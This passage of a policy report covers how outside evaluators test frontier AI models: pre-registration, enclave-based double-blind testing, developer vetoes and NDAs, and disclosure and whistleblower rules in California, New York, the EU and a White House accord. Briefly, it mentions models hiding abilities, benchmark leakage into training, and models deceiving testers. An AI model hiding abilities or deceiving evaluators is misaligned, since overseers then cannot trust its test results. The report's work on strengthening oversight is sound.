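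AI evaluators have a similar choice of measures. METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but another evaluator could have published only the most convenient one. If that evaluator had registered its main method beforehand, readers would notice if it had switched to another. Registration should be practical for routine tests, because UK AISI already writes its methods before it receives a model. Evaluators would still need to be free to change their plans when a model does something unexpected, and they would need to explain the change.

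Large heart disease trials funded by the US government offer some evidence that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance. Treatments and trial methods also changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

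People don't always register properly, however. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 published trials in three fields of medicine. Researchers had adequately registered fewer than half of them, and in 31% of the adequately registered trials, the published main measure differed from the registered one.

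Even a legal duty to report results had limited success. American law requires many clinical trials to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, about 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could impose large daily fines but had not yet imposed any.

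A voluntary AI register would probably have lower compliance than this at first, since it would have neither fines nor powerful journals to enforce it. But even poor compliance would be informative. DeVito and colleagues could identify each late trial and its sponsor because the trials were registered, whereas nobody can make an equivalent list of overdue AI evaluations.

Medicine also has a precedent for sealed entries. When a company tests a medical device that American regulators have not yet cleared for sale, the public website normally doesn't show the trial's registration until the device is cleared. This protects the company's plans, but the trial of a device that never gets clearance may never become visible. A one-year limit on sealing would prevent that in an AI register.

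### Double-blind evaluation

Developers would have fewer grounds for redaction if evaluators learned fewer secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) tested a way to evaluate a model without showing the evaluator the model's weights or the developer the test questions.

The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. Even the owner of the computer can't read the data inside. The chip can also produce a signed hash of the software it is running, which outsiders can compare with the software they expected. An evaluation then runs as follows:

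1. The developer prepares the model, the evaluator prepares the questions, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both check the signed hash of the software inside.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, each can give the other a fake version of the model or test to practise with.
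5. Each side uploads its real material and code in encrypted form. It may hide parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

This also guards against accidental leaks, since questions sent through an ordinary API may get into training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

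The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model with secret weights, on questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing standards, held the keys to the questions and answers and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. In an earlier trial in 2024, UK AISI and Anthropic used only five questions and GPT-2, an old model with public weights, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

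The pilot still required trust. The team could not run Gemini using only open-source components, so some of Google's code went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluator had to trust the company whose model it was testing.

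Evaluators can also protect their questions more simply. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's results on them with its results on the others. If a model does much better on the tasks that outsiders have seen, some of those tasks may have leaked into its training data. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. These measures don't hide the questions from a developer that runs the model, but they make cheating less useful and easier to detect.

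In double-blind testing, the two sides choose who receives the result, but a contract can still forbid either of them to reveal it. OpenAI's Supplier contract, for example, makes the output of an unreleased model confidential regardless of how the evaluator obtained it. Trask and colleagues describe their method in detail but don't report how Gemini scored.

The method could still help an evaluator negotiate. Developers often justify their right to approve a report by saying that it might contain secrets the evaluator learned during the evaluation. If the evaluator received only answers to its own questions, the developer would have much less to check and would need another reason to read the draft.

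*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes extending the enclave idea to a model's internal computations. A standard interface would show evaluators useful signals without revealing the weights, and output controls would limit how much information they could extract. This might help detect a model that is hiding an ability, but it would not help METR find out how Anthropic phrased a question to its employees, or help Apollo learn from an engineer that monitoring had failed. Evaluators need to read documents and talk to people to learn such things, so they would still need confidentiality agreements.

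### Whether developers would give less access

Any of these proposals could make developers less willing to invite evaluators. Suppose ten developers accept an evaluation if they can veto the report, and they allow five reports to appear. Without the veto, three developers refuse and the other seven reports all appear. The public gets two more reports, but three developers no longer receive a private warning about problems they could have fixed before launch.

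The three that refuse may be the ones with the most to hide. In that case, the seven published reports would make the industry look safer than it is, just as selective publication does. A register would have no evaluations to list for these three developers, but it could still show that they had launched models without any external testing, which might encourage customers and politicians to ask why.

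The Frontier Risk Report suggests that access and independence don't always conflict. According to METR, the four companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in any earlier engagement of this kind. METR had reduced the risk of taking part by letting companies withdraw silently and by avoiding comparisons between them. The result is encouraging for work with companies already willing to work with METR, but it is little evidence of how companies that have never invited METR would respond.

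Developers could also avoid stricter terms by choosing a more accommodating evaluator. Accenture, for example, is large enough to replace several nonprofits and will probably at first need Anthropic's approval to publish. Twelve organisations that agree on a standard can't prevent this, but they can help readers see the difference by publishing their terms with every report.

A temporary veto might reassure a nervous developer without giving it permanent control. Anthropic had a veto over METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 because the arrangement was a pilot. A contract could state when the veto ends, for instance after the second report or after one year. Without a stated end, a developer can keep calling the arrangement a pilot indefinitely.

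## Disclosure required by law or promised to governments

Developers can choose whether to follow AEF-1 or take part in a public register, but they must comply with laws. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on advanced AI that deals with outside evaluation, and six companies have made related promises to the White House.

| Instrument | Must the developer have an external evaluation? | What it must disclose | Who receives this |
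|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | The same | The public |
| EU Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act | Yes, with two exceptions | All relevant results, the evaluator's access and resources, and the reasons for choosing it | The EU's AI Office; the public gets at most a summary |
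| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | Yes, an audit of its safety controls | The auditor's report | A committee of the company's board |

None of the four gives an evaluator a clear right to publish its own report, so the contract still decides that.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a transparency report on its website by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

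*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this last item as the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". A company that used none could presumably say so in one sentence. SB 53 doesn't define "extent", and its list of required contents omits the evaluator's name, the length of the test, the version tested, who paid and who approved the text.

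According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A private promise of confidentiality isn't a permitted reason, so an NDA alone wouldn't justify redacting an evaluator's involvement. But the developer only has to summarise, and leaving a detail out of a summary may not count as redacting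 it.

SB 53 treats agreements with the federal government more favorably than others, since it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If an agreement with CAISI forbade any mention of its tests, the developer could argue that it does not have to report the tests.

A developer also doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that never reaches customers. The California Legislature defined "deploy" to exclude giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to publish the report before METR could start work. But if the developer then cancels the model, it never has to tell the public about the evaluation.

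SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits. If Anthropic broke such a commitment, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered by this rule. Developers can also avoid such penalties by promising less. The institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

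Sources disagree somewhat about how much the law can achieve without outside checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a strong verification requirement, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check its reports, but says developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published statements form a record that people can later hold against them.

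That record deters a company only if contrary evidence is likely to emerge. An outside evaluator may be one of the few parties with such evidence, and an NDA may stop the evaluator from publishing it. The two arguments therefore depend partly on what evaluators can tell the authorities.

### What developers have reported since January

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Around the same time, Brundage and colleagues cited analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting on outside evaluations had declined.

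Three models released since SB 53 took effect show how much the disclosures vary. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 named Apollo and explained why Apollo had given no formal assessment. This seems to be more than the law requires, since Anthropic could probably have complied by writing that an outside organisation had briefly examined the model.

In April, OpenAI said external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the repaired safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. That statement alone might satisfy the duty to summarise the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement, unless a court or the attorney general interpreted "extent" more strictly.

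In June, METR provided the most useful information about the evaluation terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its post disclosed the NDA, the access METR had received and OpenAI's right to approve the text. SB 53 does not require disclosure of any of these.

These examples suggest that the law sets a low minimum that careful developers already exceed. The law probably matters most for a company that would otherwise not have disclosed outside testing. Even then, a reader couldn't count engagements from a phrase such as "several external experts".

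### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's wording on third-party evaluators and allows redactions on the same grounds. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two states require identical transparency reports, so one document should usually satisfy both.

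New York also dropped a stronger rule in its original bill that would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The two laws differ more in what they require developers to tell officials. New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to this office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation of the act can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years naming their owners and contact people. The statement does not have to list external evaluators, though the New York State Senate could easily have required this.

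Both states also require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. "Any assessment" seems broad enough to include one by an outside evaluator, such as METR's work inside Anthropic. Officials could therefore learn of evaluations of models that the public has never heard of. But both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain them by request.

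### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows the testing to be internal or external. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding. Independent experts drafted it, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

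Under the Code, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip this in two cases:

- The model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks.
- The company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

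The first exception mostly helps smaller or weaker models, since a new flagship normally beats its predecessor. The second would be hard to use honestly unless METR, Apollo, SecureBio and others were all too busy.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer also must not control the evaluator's conclusions. This would rule out a contract that let the developer rewrite them. It is less clear whether it rules out a right to approve findings before publication, because an evaluator can reach a conclusion freely and still be unable to publish it.

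The Code requires something like an NDA, because evaluators who need access to commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. In return, developers may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without its express permission. They must also provide enough access, information, time and computing power. A test shorter than 20 business days isn't automatically a breach, because the Code gives that figure only as an example and lets the time vary with the risk and the method.

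Most of the resulting information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer must normally give the office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

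The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the access and resources that external evaluators had, unless the evaluators send this description to the AI Office themselves. Finally, it must explain the choice of evaluator or, if there was none, which exception applied. The AI Office should therefore know most of the terms that readers of system cards have to guess.

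Evaluators' reports are a partial exception. A developer has to include them only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and must leave evaluators in control of publishing their findings. An NDA could therefore keep an evaluator's full report from the AI Office. The developer would still have to supply the relevant results, but the office would read the developer's account of them, which might omit the evaluator's doubts.

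The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the European Commission does not list the evaluator's name, access or testing time among the summary's contents. A good American system card may give more detail than the European summary about who tested a model and for how long.

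### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

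The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee to meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that day.

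Mascellino mentions no requirement in the accord that a company publish the auditor's report or send it to the government, and Stan lists no deadline for publication. The report goes to the company's own directors, who have duties to shareholders and may prefer to keep an unfavorable audit private. An auditor's criticism could still help, since a board committee can order changes that an outside evaluator can only recommend.

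The accord may increase external work much more than it increases what the public sees. If all six companies hire auditors and none publishes the reports, there will be at least six new engagements under terms that outsiders don't know. Some of the work may still become public, because OpenAI counts towards the accord its November agreements, which let evaluators publish some of their findings.

### Bills in Congress

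*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of December 4, 2026.

The proposals differ in how officials would get their information. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would presumably need evidence about the model first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems that a developer had not reported.

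Information given to officials wouldn't automatically become public. Federal employees can face prosecution for revealing trade secrets they learn at work, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. A government evaluator might therefore be unable to publish even without an NDA. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep requiring public reports.

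### Where an NDA stops

An NDA can't prevent every disclosure to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under American trade secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Suppose an evaluator's employee has seen test results showing that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but the developer claims in its transparency report that the model doesn't. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The employee could therefore report a suspected violation by sending the evidence in confidence to California's attorney general. Before SB 53, the same false statement might not have broken any law the employee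 could point to. The state's disclosure duties thus make the federal protection more useful, even though they don't require an evaluation.

The immunity has large gaps. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, or reporting a dangerous model when no law has been broken. It protects against liability under trade secret law, but a developer might sue for breach of contract instead. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract that stops people from reporting violations to the authorities, but an evaluator's employee could not be sure of winning. The immunity also doesn't prevent the developer from refusing to work with the evaluator again.

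OpenAI's Researcher contract allows disclosures that the law requires, such as a response to a subpoena. This exception does not cover a voluntary report to the attorney general, which the law permits but does not require.

SB 53 also has whistleblower rules, which bar developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or some people within the organisation. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which normally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A finding that a model sometimes deceives its testers might not qualify.

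The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but didn't say who the employer must be. Read literally, the definition fits a METR researcher very well, and an NDA between METR and a developer is a contract that could prevent that researcher from reporting.

Other parts of the law suggest a narrower reading. Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through a workplace notice or in writing once a year, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Both duties make most sense for a developer's own staff. A self-employed evaluator may not be an employee at all. Until a court decides, an evaluator's staff can't safely assume that SB 53 protects them.

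The same ambiguity affects a developer's employees who want to talk to an embedded evaluator. SB 53 protects a report to another covered employee who has authority to investigate the problem. If METR's team counted as covered employees, telling them about a serious danger might be protected. If not, an engineer would be safer reporting it to the attorney general than to the evaluator.

MultiState notes that New York lawmakers removed the whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it became law, although the state's general employment law may still apply.

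European protection is wider. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to violations of the Act, so an evaluator's staff would probably qualify. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. The Code lists several signs of a healthy company, and one is that it doesn't retaliate against anyone who learned of a systemic risk through work for the company and told the authorities. This wording isn't limited to employees, but it is an example of good practice rather than a separate duty.

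### Telling a regulator or telling the public

A regulator can receive evidence that would be harmful to publish. Officials could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, for example, without giving it to competitors. They could also compare several companies' reports, which no single developer can do and METR has avoided doing in public.

Regulators can also act on what they read, and developers may be more candid with officials who must keep the information confidential than in a document that customers, investors and opposing lawyers will study.

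When reports to a regulator are confidential, people outside it have to trust that it has enough skilled staff, that it read the reports carefully, and that politics didn't influence its response. CAISI, which reportedly stopped publishing its research in 2026, shows how this can go wrong. If a regulator misses a flaw in a report, no independent researcher can point it out. Customers also have to choose between models long before any investigation ends.

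After launch, the public could see the evaluator's name, the dates, the versions tested and the overall verdict, while only a regulator would see training methods, attack techniques and unreleased models' scores. SB 53 and the Code both divide information roughly this way, but they make too little of it public.

Officials could publish counts of external evaluations without new evidence from developers. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to count evaluations. The AI Office is even better placed to do so, because every Model Report must either describe the external evaluators or justify their absence. Each year, it could publish how many models had external evaluators, how many did not, and how long a test typically lasted. These figures would not reveal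 release plans, because the models would already be on the market. They would leave out cancelled models and models not offered in Europe.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers base public disclosures on the confidential reports they already send to the states, with sensitive parts removed. The extra cost per report should be fairly low, though the paper did not measure it. The developer would still choose what to remove.

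A bill in the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire a third-party verifier every year to report on whether they had followed their safety frameworks and whether their redactions complied with the law. If the verifier could publish its finding on redactions, readers could judge whether to trust the redactions in a transparency report without seeing the redacted text. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows that a Senate bill on third-party verification went to committee on May 15, 2026, with no action since.
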